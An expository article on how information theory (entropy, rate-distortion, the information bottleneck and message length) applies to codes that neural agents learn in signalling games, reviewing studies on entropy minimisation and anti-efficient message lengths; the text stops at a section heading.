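# Rate-Distortion, the Information Bottleneck and Message Length in Codes Learned by Agents

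## What would an efficient message between two agents look like?

Emergent communication is the study of codes that artificial agents develop themselves. Researchers give two or more agents, usually neural networks, a task they can solve only by exchanging messages, and reward them when they succeed. The researchers supply no vocabulary or grammar, so the messages start as arbitrary strings of symbols and acquire their use through training.

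Information theory offers a natural yardstick for such codes because it gives the minimum a sender must transmit for a receiver to recover what it needs. A message can be efficient because it contains few symbols, because it carries few bits of information, or because the bits it carries are the ones that matter to the receiver. A code that is efficient in one of these senses may be inefficient in another. For example, it can carry the minimum of information and still use far too many symbols.

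### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the usual set-up, the signalling game, in 1969. He treated a convention of meaning as the solution to a coordination problem that a sender and a receiver face repeatedly. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026), a study of simulated bee-like agents, describes the game as the formal foundation of much computational work on how codes arise.

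In each round, the sender observes a state of the world, called the input in these experiments, and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and picks an act. Both earn a reward if the act suits the input. Messages have no meaning at the start, so the agents must learn by trial and error which message to send for each input and which act to pick for each message. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains the simplest learning rule with urns. The sender has an urn for each input, filled with balls labeled with messages, and the receiver has an urn for each message, filled with balls labeled with acts. Each agent draws a ball from the relevant urn and sends the message or performs the act on the label. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind it drew, which makes that choice slightly more likely the next time it draws from that urn.

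Neural networks have since replaced the urns. In the setup of *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025), the receiver must pick out the input the sender saw from several candidates. In a stricter version, the receiver gets no candidates and must reproduce the input itself. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues used the stricter version in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) and let messages vary in length by reserving one symbol of the alphabet as an end marker. The sender emits symbols one at a time until it emits the marker. If it reaches a length cap first, the program appends the marker. The receiver answers only after reading the whole message.

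In a small example, a factory has four machines. The sender, a camera, sees which machine has stopped, and the receiver, a repair robot in another room, must drive to the right one. Machine 1 accounts for half of all stoppages, machine 2 for a quarter, and machines 3 and 4 for an eighth each. The alphabet consists of a, b and an end marker, written # below.

| Machine | Share of stoppages | Message | Symbols |
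|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | # | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | a# | 2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | b# | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | aa# | 3 |

The message for the most common stoppage contains only the marker, which works as long as the receiver can tell that the sender has finished. The average message length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.625 symbols.

### Symbols, bits and useful bits

Counting symbols is easy. Counting information requires a measure of how much the receiver did not know, and for this Shannon used entropy. For a random variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

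H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability p. The value of log₂(1/p) is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8, so the factory's entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely machines would have an entropy of 2 bits. The factory's entropy is lower because the robot can already guess machine 1 with some success, so it needs slightly less information.

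Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which the message M removes:

I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M),

where H(X|M) is the average entropy of the input once the receiver has read the message. The code in the table leaves no doubt about the machine, so H(X|M) is zero and the message carries all 1.75 bits.

Suppose the camera now puts ten a's in front of every message. The robot still identifies the machine every time, and the mutual information is still exactly 1.75 bits, but the average length rises from 1.625 symbols to 11.625. Mutual information depends only on which inputs go with which messages and how often, so making the messages longer does not change it as long as they stay distinct.

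A message can carry more information than the receiver needs. Suppose that the robot will find the stopped machine by itself and needs to know only which toolkit to bring: the electrical kit for machine 1, the mechanical kit for the other three. The code in the table carries 1.75 bits, but choosing the kit takes only one. A code with just two messages, # for machine 1 and a# for the rest, carries one bit and averages 1.5 symbols, and the robot brings the right kit just as often. I(X;M) is usually called the complexity of the code, and informativeness is how well the receiver recovers the intended meaning, here the kit. The two codes are equally informative, but the two-message code is less complex. Engineers who design communication for teams of machines have moved towards judging messages by their use to the receiver. Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Goal-Oriented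 Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that such a system succeeds to the extent that its messages help the agents finish the task, and that faithful transmission has no value beyond that.

### Why frequent inputs should get short messages

If the more frequent of two inputs has the longer message, swapping their messages shortens the average by the difference in frequency times the difference in length. In the factory, giving aa# to machine 1 and # to machine 4 would add (1/2 − 1/8) × 2 = 0.75 symbols per stoppage. *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin, 2019) generalizes this swap into a theorem. Whatever lengths are permissible, the average is smallest exactly when the code uses the shortest ones available and assigns them in order of frequency, with the shortest going to the most frequent input. The theorem does not depend on how the strings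 look or on what rules make them permissible.

Human languages show the same ordering. George Kingsley Zipf observed in 1935 that frequent words tend to be short, a pattern now called the law of abbreviation. Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, list twenty languages in which researchers have confirmed it. Zipf attributed the pattern to two pressures, to be understood and to save effort. Short strings are limited in number, and using them for the most frequent meanings saves the most effort. Kanwal and colleagues add that this argument presupposes words of varying length, so it would not apply to a code in which every word fills a block of fixed size.

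Shannon's source coding theorem says that if a receiver can split a code into separate messages without ambiguity, the code must average at least H(X)/log₂ a symbols per input, where a is the number of symbols in the alphabet. This bound is the average of the inputs' ideal lengths. An input of probability p has an ideal length of log₂(1/p)/log₂ a symbols, so halving the probability adds a fixed amount of length. Huffman's procedure finds a code with the shortest possible average length. With two symbols, it joins the two least probable inputs into one item, adds their probabilities, and repeats until a single item remains. Each join adds one binary digit to the codeword of every input in the joined item. In the factory, it joins machines 3 and 4, then adds machine 2, then machine 1, which gives the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. They average 1.75 binary digits, exactly the entropy. Because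 codeword lengths must be whole numbers, a Huffman code can exceed the bound, but always by less than one symbol.

Shannon's bound depends on the receiver being able to cut a run of messages in the right places. Without spaces, "together" can also be read as "to get her". Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues distinguish codes whose strings are merely distinct from codes that a receiver can also segment when the strings run together. Merely distinct strings can be shorter, but only because something else, such as a space or a pause, marks where each one ends. In the signalling game, the end marker does this, and it counts as a symbol. Because it appears only in last position, no message is the beginning of another, and Shannon's bound applies.

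The best end-marked code follows from the swap argument. With a symbols, one of them the marker, there is one message of length 1, a − 1 messages of length 2, (a − 1)² of length 3, and so on. Rank the inputs by frequency and give each the shortest message still free. The input of rank r then gets length

l = min{n : Σ (a−1)^(k−1) ≥ r, summing over k from 1 to n}.

With a = 3, the lengths are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, and the factory code uses these lengths. Chaabouni and colleagues use this assignment as their benchmark, and from here on "optimal code" means this assignment.

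### A thousand inputs and forty symbols

Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment has 1,000 inputs. The input of rank r occurs with probability proportional to 1/r, which is close to the distribution of words in natural language. The most frequent input occurs 13% of the time, and the rarest occurs a thousand times less often. One of their alphabets has 40 symbols, including the end marker, which is close to the alphabet size of the written languages they compared.

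The entropy of this distribution is about 7.5 bits. One symbol out of 40 can carry log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits, so no code can average fewer than 1.41 symbols. The optimal end-marked code gives length 1 to the top input, length 2 to the next 39, and length 3 to the remaining 960. These groups account for 13%, 44% and 43% of occurrences, so the average length is 2.29 symbols. A constant-length code needs 3 symbols, because it takes two ordinary symbols to distinguish 1,000 inputs (39 × 39 = 1,521 pairs) and one more for the marker.

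So variable length saves about 0.7 symbols on average, a little under a quarter. The saving is modest partly because the long tail of rare inputs makes up nearly half of all occurrences, and each of these takes three symbols. The saving comes from the skew in frequencies, since the same code would average 2.96 symbols if all 1,000 inputs were equally frequent.

The other reason is that the marker takes up a whole position in every message. A Huffman code that could use all 40 symbols anywhere would average about 1.55 symbols, close to the entropy. The marker still has to be counted. Without it the optimal code would seem to average 1.29 symbols, which is below Shannon's bound. An average that low is possible only because the ending of a message also carries information, since the receiver learns something when the sender stops after one symbol. If both agents knew in advance that every message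 had exactly two symbols, they could drop the marker, and 1,600 pairs would cover all the inputs with messages of length 2. Variable length therefore saves symbols only under the game's rule that every message must close with a marker.

Smaller alphabets leave more room to shorten messages. The table shows the average number of symbols per message for the same 1,000 inputs, and the last two columns include the marker.

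| Alphabet size | Entropy in symbols | Optimal end-marked code | Constant length with marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.23 | 3.55 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.82 | 5 |
| 40 | 1.41 | 2.29 | 3 |

With an alphabet of five symbols, a variable-length code is on average 41% shorter than a constant-length code and comes within a tenth of the entropy bound. With an alphabet of 40, a variable-length code can save little, but messages can still be far longer than necessary. Chaabouni and colleagues capped messages at 30 symbols. A code that always fills the cap can identify each input perfectly, but its messages are thirteen times the optimal length, and networks trained with no penalty on length used nearly the full 30 symbols.

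### When the receiver can live with errors

So far the receiver had to get every input right. Rate-distortion theory covers the case in which it does not. One first chooses a distortion function d(x, x̂), a number that scores how bad it is for the receiver to end up with x̂ when the truth was x. The rate-distortion function is then the smallest mutual information that keeps the average distortion down to D. In the notation of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, with a few letters changed, it is

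R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all mappings p(x̂|x) whose average distortion is at most D.

The mappings may involve chance: the same x can lead now to one x̂ and now to another.

Suppose a sender watches tosses of a fair coin, a receiver must report each toss, and the distortion D is the share of wrong reports. The rate-distortion function is then R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) is the entropy of an event with probability D. Perfect reports need 1 bit per toss. Tolerating errors in 11% of tosses lowers the rate to about half a bit. Reports that are wrong half the time need no message, since the receiver can guess.

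A sender can use half a bit per toss by transmitting every other toss and letting the receiver guess the rest, which leaves 25% of the reports wrong. The theoretical minimum at that rate is 11%. If 25% errors are acceptable, 0.19 bits per toss is enough. Better codes spread a small chance of error evenly over all the tosses. They must encode many tosses together, because no code can send half a bit about one toss.

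### When only part of the input matters

The trouble with rate-distortion theory, as Tishby and colleagues saw it, is that somebody has to supply the distortion function, and often nobody knows the right one. Their example is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, and it preserves the words. Whether it preserves what matters depends on whether the listener cares about the words or about who was speaking. Their solution is to name a second variable Y, the thing that the receiver really wants to know, and to let the statistics linking X and Y determine what counts as an error. The message should say little about X and much about Y. This is the information bottleneck, and a sender that solves it minimises

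I(X;M) − β I(M;Y).

The first term is complexity. The second is informativeness, which *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls relevance. β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of informativeness is worth. An equivalent form maximizes I(M;Y) among senders with I(X;M) ≤ R, for a fixed limit R.

Suppose now that the four machines in the factory stop equally often and that the right toolkit is no longer certain. Machine 1 needs the electrical kit 90% of the time, machine 2 80%, machine 3 20% and machine 4 10%. A message that names the machine has a complexity of 2 bits and carries 0.405 bits about the kit. A message that says only "machine 1 or 2" or "machine 3 or 4" has a complexity of 1 bit and carries 0.390 bits about the kit. The second message therefore has half the complexity and keeps 96% of the useful information. A sender that uses no randomness does best by sending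 nothing when β is below about 2.6, sending the 1-bit message when β is between 2.6 and about 70, and naming the machine when β is higher.

Tishby and colleagues derived the form of the solution. To state it one needs the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two distributions p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

It is the average number of bits that a person wastes by designing a code for q when the outcomes really follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q coincide. In the best bottleneck code, the probability that input x leads to message m is proportional to

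p(m) × 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|m))).

An input therefore tends to be assigned to messages whose implications for Y resemble its own. In the factory, the group of machines 1 and 2 needs the electrical kit 85% of the time. Putting machine 1 in that group gives a divergence of 0.016 bits, while putting it with machines 3 and 4 would give 2.02 bits. The similarity between machines 1 and 2 follows from the toolkit statistics and doesn't have to be specified in advance.

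The problem is trivial when β is 1 or less. The camera sees only the machine, so a message cannot carry more information about the toolkit than it carries about the machine. Hence I(M;Y) ≤ I(X;M), and the objective is at least (1 − β) I(X;M). As *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) points out, this bound cannot be negative when β ≤ 1, and an empty message brings the objective to zero. Many machine-learning papers put β on the other term and maximise I(M;Y) − β I(X;M), so a large β in those papers means strong compression.

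### A bound that networks can train on

A neural network that is to minimise I(X;M) has to be able to compute it. Mutual information is itself an average KL divergence, between the sender's distribution over messages for a given input and its distribution over messages overall:

I(X;M) = average over x of D(p(m|x)‖p(m)).

The trouble is p(m). To compute it one must average the sender's behaviour over every possible input, which is hopeless when the inputs are images. The way out is to replace p(m) with a fixed distribution r(m), called a prior, that the researcher chooses in advance. The ratio inside the logarithm splits into two factors,

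p(m|x)/r(m) = [p(m|x)/p(m)] × [p(m)/r(m)],

and taking logarithms and averaging over inputs and messages gives

average over x of D(p(m|x)‖r(m)) = I(X;M) + D(p(m)‖r(m)).

The last term is a KL divergence and cannot be negative, so the left-hand side, which is easy to compute, is at least as large as the mutual information for any r. Tishby and colleagues prove that the left-hand side is smallest when r equals p(m), where it equals the mutual information. In the first factory example, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a uniform prior over the four messages gives an estimate of 2 bits. The true value is 1.75 bits, and the 0.25-bit difference is the divergence between the real message frequencies and the uniform prior.

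*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) used this bound to train neural networks. Its encoder, which corresponds to the sender, maps each image to a Gaussian distribution over codes, with its own mean and spread. The prior is a fixed standard Gaussian, and the loss is the ordinary prediction error plus β times the divergence between the two distributions. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the method cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. With β above roughly 0.01, the error rate rose sharply because the code then carried fewer than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. For the best networks, the bound was roughly 10 to 100 bits, though the codes may have carried less because this is an upper bound. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) applies the same bound to messages between agents, using the sender's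 state and the message it transmits.

One choice of prior ties the bound to the length of messages. Imagine a monkey that hits the a keys of a typewriter at random, one key being the end marker, until it hits the marker. It types a given message of length |m| with probability 1/a multiplied by itself |m| times. Chaabouni and colleagues use such a monkey as a second benchmark, and Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues proved that its output is already optimal in their sense, with the shortest strings the most frequent. If r is the monkey's distribution, the bound becomes

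I(X;M) ≤ (average length) × log₂ a − H(M|X),

where H(M|X) is the randomness in the sender's choice of message. Two terms that designers often put into the training loss for other reasons appear here side by side. The average length is what a length penalty charges for, and H(M|X) is what entropy regularisation, a term that keeps the sender's choices random so that it explores, rewards. The inequality also runs in one direction only. Short messages force the information down. Low information puts no ceiling on length.

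### Getting from few bits to few symbols

Two separate obstacles stand between a low mutual information and a short message.

One is waste in the symbols. If each of the 1,000 inputs gets a distinct message of 30 symbols, the mutual information is 7.5 bits, but sending the raw symbols takes 30 × 5.32 ≈ 160 bits. Entropy coding reduces this waste. An engineer counts how often each message occurs, builds a Huffman code or something similar from those counts, gives both agents the table, and sends the codewords in place of the symbols. The average drops below 8.5 bits per message. The agents' own code doesn't change, because the compression happens in a layer beneath it, so if the designer never builds that layer, all 30 symbols are sent.

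Entropy coding does not remove the other obstacle, which is randomness in the sender. Suppose a sender reports each toss of a fair coin but randomly flips 11% of its reports. Each message carries half a bit of mutual information, which is the rate-distortion minimum for that error rate. But each message is a binary digit, and heads and tails are equally common among the messages, so an entropy coder still needs 1 bit per message. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) gives the general rule that entropy-coding a random message takes H(M|X) bits more than the mutual information. Here that is the other half bit, which encodes the sender's noise. For a sender without randomness, H(M|X) = 0.

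To reach the half bit, the sender must treat many tosses as one input. Tishby and colleagues' statement that mutual information is the lower limit on the rate rests on this kind of asymptotic argument about long sequences. For a single message, Li (2026) gives the tightest answer so far in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*. Sender and receiver use a shared source of random numbers to generate the same endless list of candidate messages. Each candidate is drawn at random from the overall message distribution and has a random arrival time, and these times increase down the list. The sender divides each arrival time by the factor by which the current input makes that candidate more likely, picks the candidate with the smallest result, and transmits only its position in the list. The message the receiver finds at that position has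 exactly the distribution that the noisy sender would have produced. The sender picks early positions most often, so a variable-length code for positions can be short.

Li shows that this takes less than about I + log₂(I + 2) + 1 bits for a message with mutual information I. For I = 100 the guarantee is under 108 bits, an overhead of less than 8%. For I = 7.5 it is under 11.8 bits. For the half-bit coin report it is 2.8 bits, far more than the 1 bit needed to send the digit itself. The single-message guarantee is weakest for small messages, the kind that most signalling games produce. Coding n inputs together reduces the overhead per input, because the total overhead grows only as half of log₂ n plus a constant. For a thousand coin tosses, the growing part is about 5 bits on top of 500.

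However, a repair robot that must set off at once cannot wait for the thousandth stoppage, and neither can any other agent that acts on each message as it arrives. If the sender uses no randomness, the designer can still apply an entropy coder to its messages. Without that coder, the sender can fill every message up to the cap without increasing a training loss that penalizes only mutual information.

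## Do learned codes carry more information than the task needs?

Most researchers who train agents on a signalling game do not penalise them for sending extra information. The agents are rewarded when the receiver answers correctly, so a sender that describes its whole input does as well as one that sends only what the receiver lacks. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, measured how much information such messages carry. They found that agents that learned the task usually sent close to the minimum it required, although the training loss did not reward this.

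### How little and how much a message can carry

Write X for the sender's input, R for what the receiver sees for itself, M for the message, A for the receiver's answer and T for the right answer. After training, both agents are deterministic: the same input always produces the same message, and the same message with the same R always produces the same answer. It follows that

H(X) ≥ H(M) ≥ H(M|R) ≥ H(A|R) ≈ H(T|R).

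The message M is a function of the input X, so several inputs can share a message but each input produces only one. H(M) therefore cannot exceed H(X). Knowing R can lower the average uncertainty about M but cannot raise it. Given R, the answer A is a function of M, so H(A | R) cannot exceed H(M | R). A well-trained receiver almost always answers correctly, so A is nearly identical to the target T.

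The entropy of the messages therefore has a floor, H(T|R), which is the information the receiver lacks, and a ceiling, H(X). Because the sender is deterministic, H(M) is also the mutual information between input and message, the complexity of the code. Any excess over the floor splits into two parts:

H(M) − H(A|R) = I(M;R) + H(M|A,R).

I(M;R) is information that the receiver already has. H(M|A,R) comes from synonyms, meaning different messages that lead to the same answer.

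### Guessing numbers and reading digits

In the game Guess Number, the sender sees a whole number from 0 to 255 as eight binary digits. The receiver sees the last k digits and must output all eight. Suppose the number is 155, or 10011011, and k is 5. The receiver sees 11011 and lacks 100. The messages must carry at least 8 − k = 3 bits, so eight different messages are enough. They can carry at most 8 bits, since a code with a separate message for each of the 256 numbers also solves the task. A correct output reveals the input and hence the message, so the code cannot contain synonyms, and any information beyond 3 bits is about digits the receiver can already see.

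In Image Classification, the sender sees two handwritten digits side by side, which form a number from 00 to 99. Kharitonov and colleagues sorted these numbers into 2, 4, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 100 classes of equal size, and the receiver, which sees only the message, must name the class. The minimum information the message must carry is the logarithm of the number of classes, from 1 bit for 2 classes to 6.64 bits for 100. In both games the main experiments used messages of one symbol from an alphabet of 1,024, so a message in this game can carry at most 10 bits. Any information above the minimum comes from using several symbols for the same class. With two classes, a sender that used a different symbol for each of the 100 numbers would send 6.64 bits when 1 is enough, and the receiver would have to learn 50 symbols for each class.

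Training such agents is awkward because picking a symbol is an all-or-nothing step. Backpropagation, the usual training method, works out how a small change in each weight would change the error, and a small change in the sender's weights usually leaves the chosen symbol as it was. The researchers tried three ways around this. REINFORCE samples a message and an answer, and makes both more likely if the result beat the recent average. The stochastic computation graph method does this for the sender only and trains the receiver by backpropagation. Gumbel-Softmax lets the sender transmit a blend of symbols during training, in which symbol i has the weight

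yᵢ = exp[(gᵢ + log pᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(gⱼ + log pⱼ)/τ],

where pᵢ is the probability the sender gives the symbol, gᵢ is random noise and τ is the temperature. If one symbol's noisy score exceeds its only rival's by 2, the blend is 55% to 45% at τ = 10 and 88% to 12% at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 the rival all but disappears. At test time the sender always sends the single most probable symbol, whatever the training method.

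Many runs failed, and the analysis covers only those that succeeded, meaning they exceeded 99% training accuracy in Guess Number or 98% accuracy on held-out images in Image Classification. In Guess Number, REINFORCE succeeded about 20% of the time. The other two methods succeeded more than half the time, and Kharitonov and colleagues' conference slides give a range of 50 to 75%. Image Classification trained reliably only with Gumbel-Softmax, where about 80% of runs succeeded.

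In those runs the entropy of the messages rose with each additional digit hidden from the receiver and stayed close to the floor under all three methods. The sender always saw the same eight digits, so the increase came from what the receiver lacked. With the digit images, entropy likewise grew with the number of classes, staying near the floor and well below 10 bits. Varying the alphabet from 256 to 4,096 symbols in Guess Number, and from 512 to 2,048 in Image Classification, made little difference. Kharitonov and colleagues also gave the receiver two extra layers, in case a weak receiver had forced the sender to work out the class itself. Entropy rose slightly for three of the seven class counts but still tracked the floor.

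Some of these configurations are much better tests than others. When the receiver sees none of the eight digits, a successful code must carry exactly 8 bits. When the receiver lacks only one digit, the sender could send anything from 1 to 8 bits and still succeed. The case for a real pressure towards low entropy depends on configurations like the second.

### What the discrete channel contributes

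Lower Gumbel-Softmax temperatures consistently led to lower message entropy in both games. At a high temperature, the receiver trains on a list of 1,024 fractions, which can carry far more information than a single symbol. At a low temperature, it trains on something close to the single symbol it will get at test time. Kharitonov and colleagues conjecture that discreteness causes the compression. REINFORCE and the stochastic computation graph method have no temperature, but they use entropy regularisation, which encourages the sender to vary its messages. Training failed when this regularisation was strong and when it was absent. Under REINFORCE, stronger regularisation raised message entropy slightly, but it stayed close to the minimum the task requires.

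If a discrete channel limits information, it might also stop networks from memorising noise. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled the class labels of training images from ten classes, so that networks could fit the labels only by memorising them image by image. Networks with an ordinary continuous connection between sender and receiver memorised them almost perfectly within 150 epochs (passes through the training data). Agents trained at τ = 10 reached 80% accuracy within 200 epochs, while agents trained at τ = 1 were still well below 20%. When only half the labels were shuffled, every system first learned the true labels and scored about 97% on the test images. The continuous networks and the τ = 10 agents then fitted the false labels and lost test accuracy, while the τ = 1 agents did neither.

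I doubt that the number of bits explains this. A sender that memorised the false labels would need to send only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the same as for true labels. The difficulty seems to be getting the sender to learn the false labels through a nearly discrete channel. A further experiment is consistent with this. At low temperature, adding a layer to the sender, before the channel, helped the agents memorise much more than adding one to the receiver.

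The other robustness test used adversarial images, in which an attacker changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. Accuracy fell less for agents trained at lower temperatures, and least at τ = 0.1, where the agents also beat the continuous networks. Removing the random noise from the channel during the attack made almost no difference, so the agents' robustness was not simply due to noise obscuring the right direction. The test covers one simple attack on images of digits.

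Later results on the benefits of discreteness are mixed. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) compared discrete and continuous messages among four agents that judged physical properties of colliding objects. Accuracy on held-out cases was similar, but the learned representation collapsed in 5 of 20 continuous runs and in none of the 20 discrete ones. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, found no advantage for discrete messages. They connected large vision networks, with 21 to 133 million parameters, through small trainable layers and had the receiver pick the sender's image out of 64. Agents with the same vision network reached about 99% accuracy with continuous messages and 78% when each message was one of 256 symbols, and the discrete code generalised no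 better to new images.

Part of that gap comes from the limited number of symbols. The receiver cannot distinguish images that share a symbol, so even a perfect code that used all 256 symbols equally often could not exceed about 89% accuracy in a 64-image game. An alphabet of 8,192 symbols raises that limit above 99%, but accuracy was still well below the continuous result. The difficulty of training through a discrete channel seems to protect small networks from memorising noise, but here it appears only to reduce accuracy.

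### Does entropy really settle at the floor?

Kharitonov and colleagues tracked message entropy during training. Entropy that started above the minimum the task requires generally fell close to it, and entropy that started below the minimum rose. They attribute this to two opposing effects. New messages help the sender make the distinctions the task needs, but the receiver has to learn to use each one, which gets harder as the number of messages grows.

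The evidence that entropy falls to the floor is weaker than the evidence that it rises to it. The researchers plotted one randomly chosen successful run per configuration for two of the training methods, and entropy started above the floor in only one configuration per method. In the others it rose from below, as it must in any successful run that starts there, because no code below the floor can solve the task. Training stopped once accuracy passed the threshold, so these runs do not show whether entropy would have stayed at the same level with more training.

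Selecting successful runs could also bias the result. If codes with many messages are harder to learn, more of them will fail, and the codes that remain will tend to be simple even if no run simplified its code. The plotted failures ease this concern somewhat, since their entropy was sometimes above and sometimes below that of the successful runs. With REINFORCE, though, the published averages cover about one run in five.

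The clearest exception comes when the receiver sees all eight digits. The floor is then zero, yet the messages carried considerable information. To test whether the receiver used any of it, Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the messages for all possible inputs and gave them to the receiver alongside its own correct input. Shuffling keeps each message as frequent as before but breaks its link to the number. A receiver that relied on messages for three missing digits would drop to about one right answer in eight. In this case accuracy barely moved, so the receiver had been ignoring the messages. Message entropy alone would have missed this, because it measures what the sender puts in. The researchers' explanation for the extra information is that the sender is under no pressure when there is no communication. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) cites a 2019 result by Lowe and colleagues that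 a sender can use its symbols consistently while the channel has no causal effect on the receiver.

Entropy can also fall without any need to communicate. Boldt and Mortensen (2022), in *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language*, proposed a model that starts with equal weights on all words, repeatedly draws words in proportion to their weights, and adds weight to those drawn. Entropy drops as some words become more popular, with no meaning or receiver involved. The model correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall with each of five training settings in four environments, although five of the 20 observed correlations were weak. One environment gave full reward whatever the agents did, and entropy still fell as training went on (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfectly steady fall).

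A fall in entropy does not show that agents are converging on what the task requires. Boldt and Mortensen confirmed that lower temperatures give lower entropy in all four of their environments. Self-reinforcement alone sets no lower limit on entropy, so it cannot explain why successful codes carry more information when the receiver lacks more, or why entropy rises when it is below what the task needs. In one of the four environments, where the receiver had to reproduce a number between −1 and 1, entropy fell and then rose again with longer training. Every extra word improves the answer in this task, so a richer code keeps helping.

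Their later study, *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, gives weaker support. Across 411 runs with randomly chosen settings, codes with higher entropy tended to be more accurate (r = 0.57), as expected if success requires information. But the researchers declined to call this strict entropy minimisation. They measured the entropy of single symbols rather than whole messages, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the minimum information the task needs.

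Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, directly penalized agents for complexity in a task where the sender guides the receiver to a landmark. Raising the penalty lowered both complexity and reward for every network design they tried, which suggests that little information could be removed without losing reward. But at equal complexity, one discrete design achieved more reward than the others, so not every code used its bits equally well.

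### Richer tasks and longer messages

The 2020 account predicts that a harder task will produce a richer code, and results from larger networks support this. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained two image-recognition networks on 1.3 million photographs. The sender sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the photograph among 128. The agents used 2,042 of the symbols, more than twice the number of object categories in the data, and about 2,500 when 4,096 were available. The sender does not know which other photographs the receiver will see, so almost any extra distinction can help. Agents trained to choose between only two photographs scored 7% in the 128-photograph game, while agents trained on that game scored 81.5%. Poorer learning explains part of that gap, since the agents trained with two photographs also did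 worse in the two-photograph game.

A code may carry enough information for the task while conveying little about the objects in the pictures. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that agents could tell photographs apart without representing the concepts they depict. Kharitonov and colleagues interpret this as agents sending little more information than they need, since naming one of about 500 categories takes 9 bits and comparing average brightness takes very few. Dessì and colleagues saw the same shortcut. When both agents saw identical copies of each image, they scored 91% on photographs and 43% on random noise, where chance is 0.8%. Cropping and recolouring each agent's copy differently cut the score on photographs to 81.5% and the score on noise to chance.

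The main results of Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) concern one-symbol messages, which all have the same length. In a supplementary test, they let the sender write several symbols and close with an end marker. Entropy still followed the minimum the task requires, but less closely as the number of possible messages grew. They computed entropy over whole messages, regardless of length, so a code can have minimal entropy and still be far too long. *LazImpa* (2020) found this combination in agents trained without a length penalty, which sent overlong messages even though the receiver used only about as many symbols as an optimal code contains.

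## Why do agents send long messages when length costs nothing?

Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents on the game with 1,000 inputs and an end marker. The reward depended on whether the receiver named the right input, not on message length. With an alphabet of 40 symbols and a maximum length of 30, the agents' messages averaged 29.40 symbols, compared with 2.29 for the optimal code, and the most frequent inputs had the longest messages. The researchers called this code anti-efficient.

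There are three main explanations. Receivers may find long messages easier to tell apart, most of the length may be padding that receivers ignore, or the training objective may implicitly favor long strings.

### How long the messages were

Both agents were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running summary called the hidden state. The sender turned the input into its first hidden state and took each symbol it picked into account when picking the next. The receiver used its final hidden state to assign a probability to each of the 1,000 inputs. The researchers trained both agents with the stochastic computation graph method and entropy regularisation. The main results were the same with REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax when training with those methods succeeded.

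Chaabouni and colleagues tried alphabets of 3, 5, 10, 40 and 1,000 symbols and maximum message lengths of 2, 6, 11 and 30, where 30 was the most their computers' memory allowed. They ran each setting 48 times, varying the size of the networks, the strength of the entropy regularisation and the random starting point. They kept a run only if the receiver got more than 99% of the inputs right, counting rare inputs as heavily as common ones. On average, 25 of the 48 runs per setting passed. Agents needed many more possible messages than there were inputs before they could learn the task.

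The table shows average message lengths at a maximum length of 30, counting the end marker and weighting each input by how often it occurs. "Random typing" is the monkey-at-the-typewriter process, except that it discards any message it has already used.

| Alphabet size | Optimal code | Random typing | Learned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
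| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

For comparison with human languages, the researchers took the 1,000 most frequent words in large collections of web text. English words averaged 3.68 characters and Arabic words 3.14. These counts seem to leave out the space that closes a word, so a fair comparison would add about one symbol to each, which is still far below the learned code's 29.40.

About half the runs failed, but the codes in the successful runs are probably not long just because short codes fail more often. *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux) repeated the experiment with an alphabet of 40 symbols and a larger receiver. All six runs succeeded, and messages still averaged 29.6 symbols with every input weighted equally. The skewed input frequencies are not responsible either. When Chaabouni and colleagues made all inputs equally frequent, messages were again very long, and significantly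 longer than random typing would produce.

### Testing whether frequent inputs get longer messages

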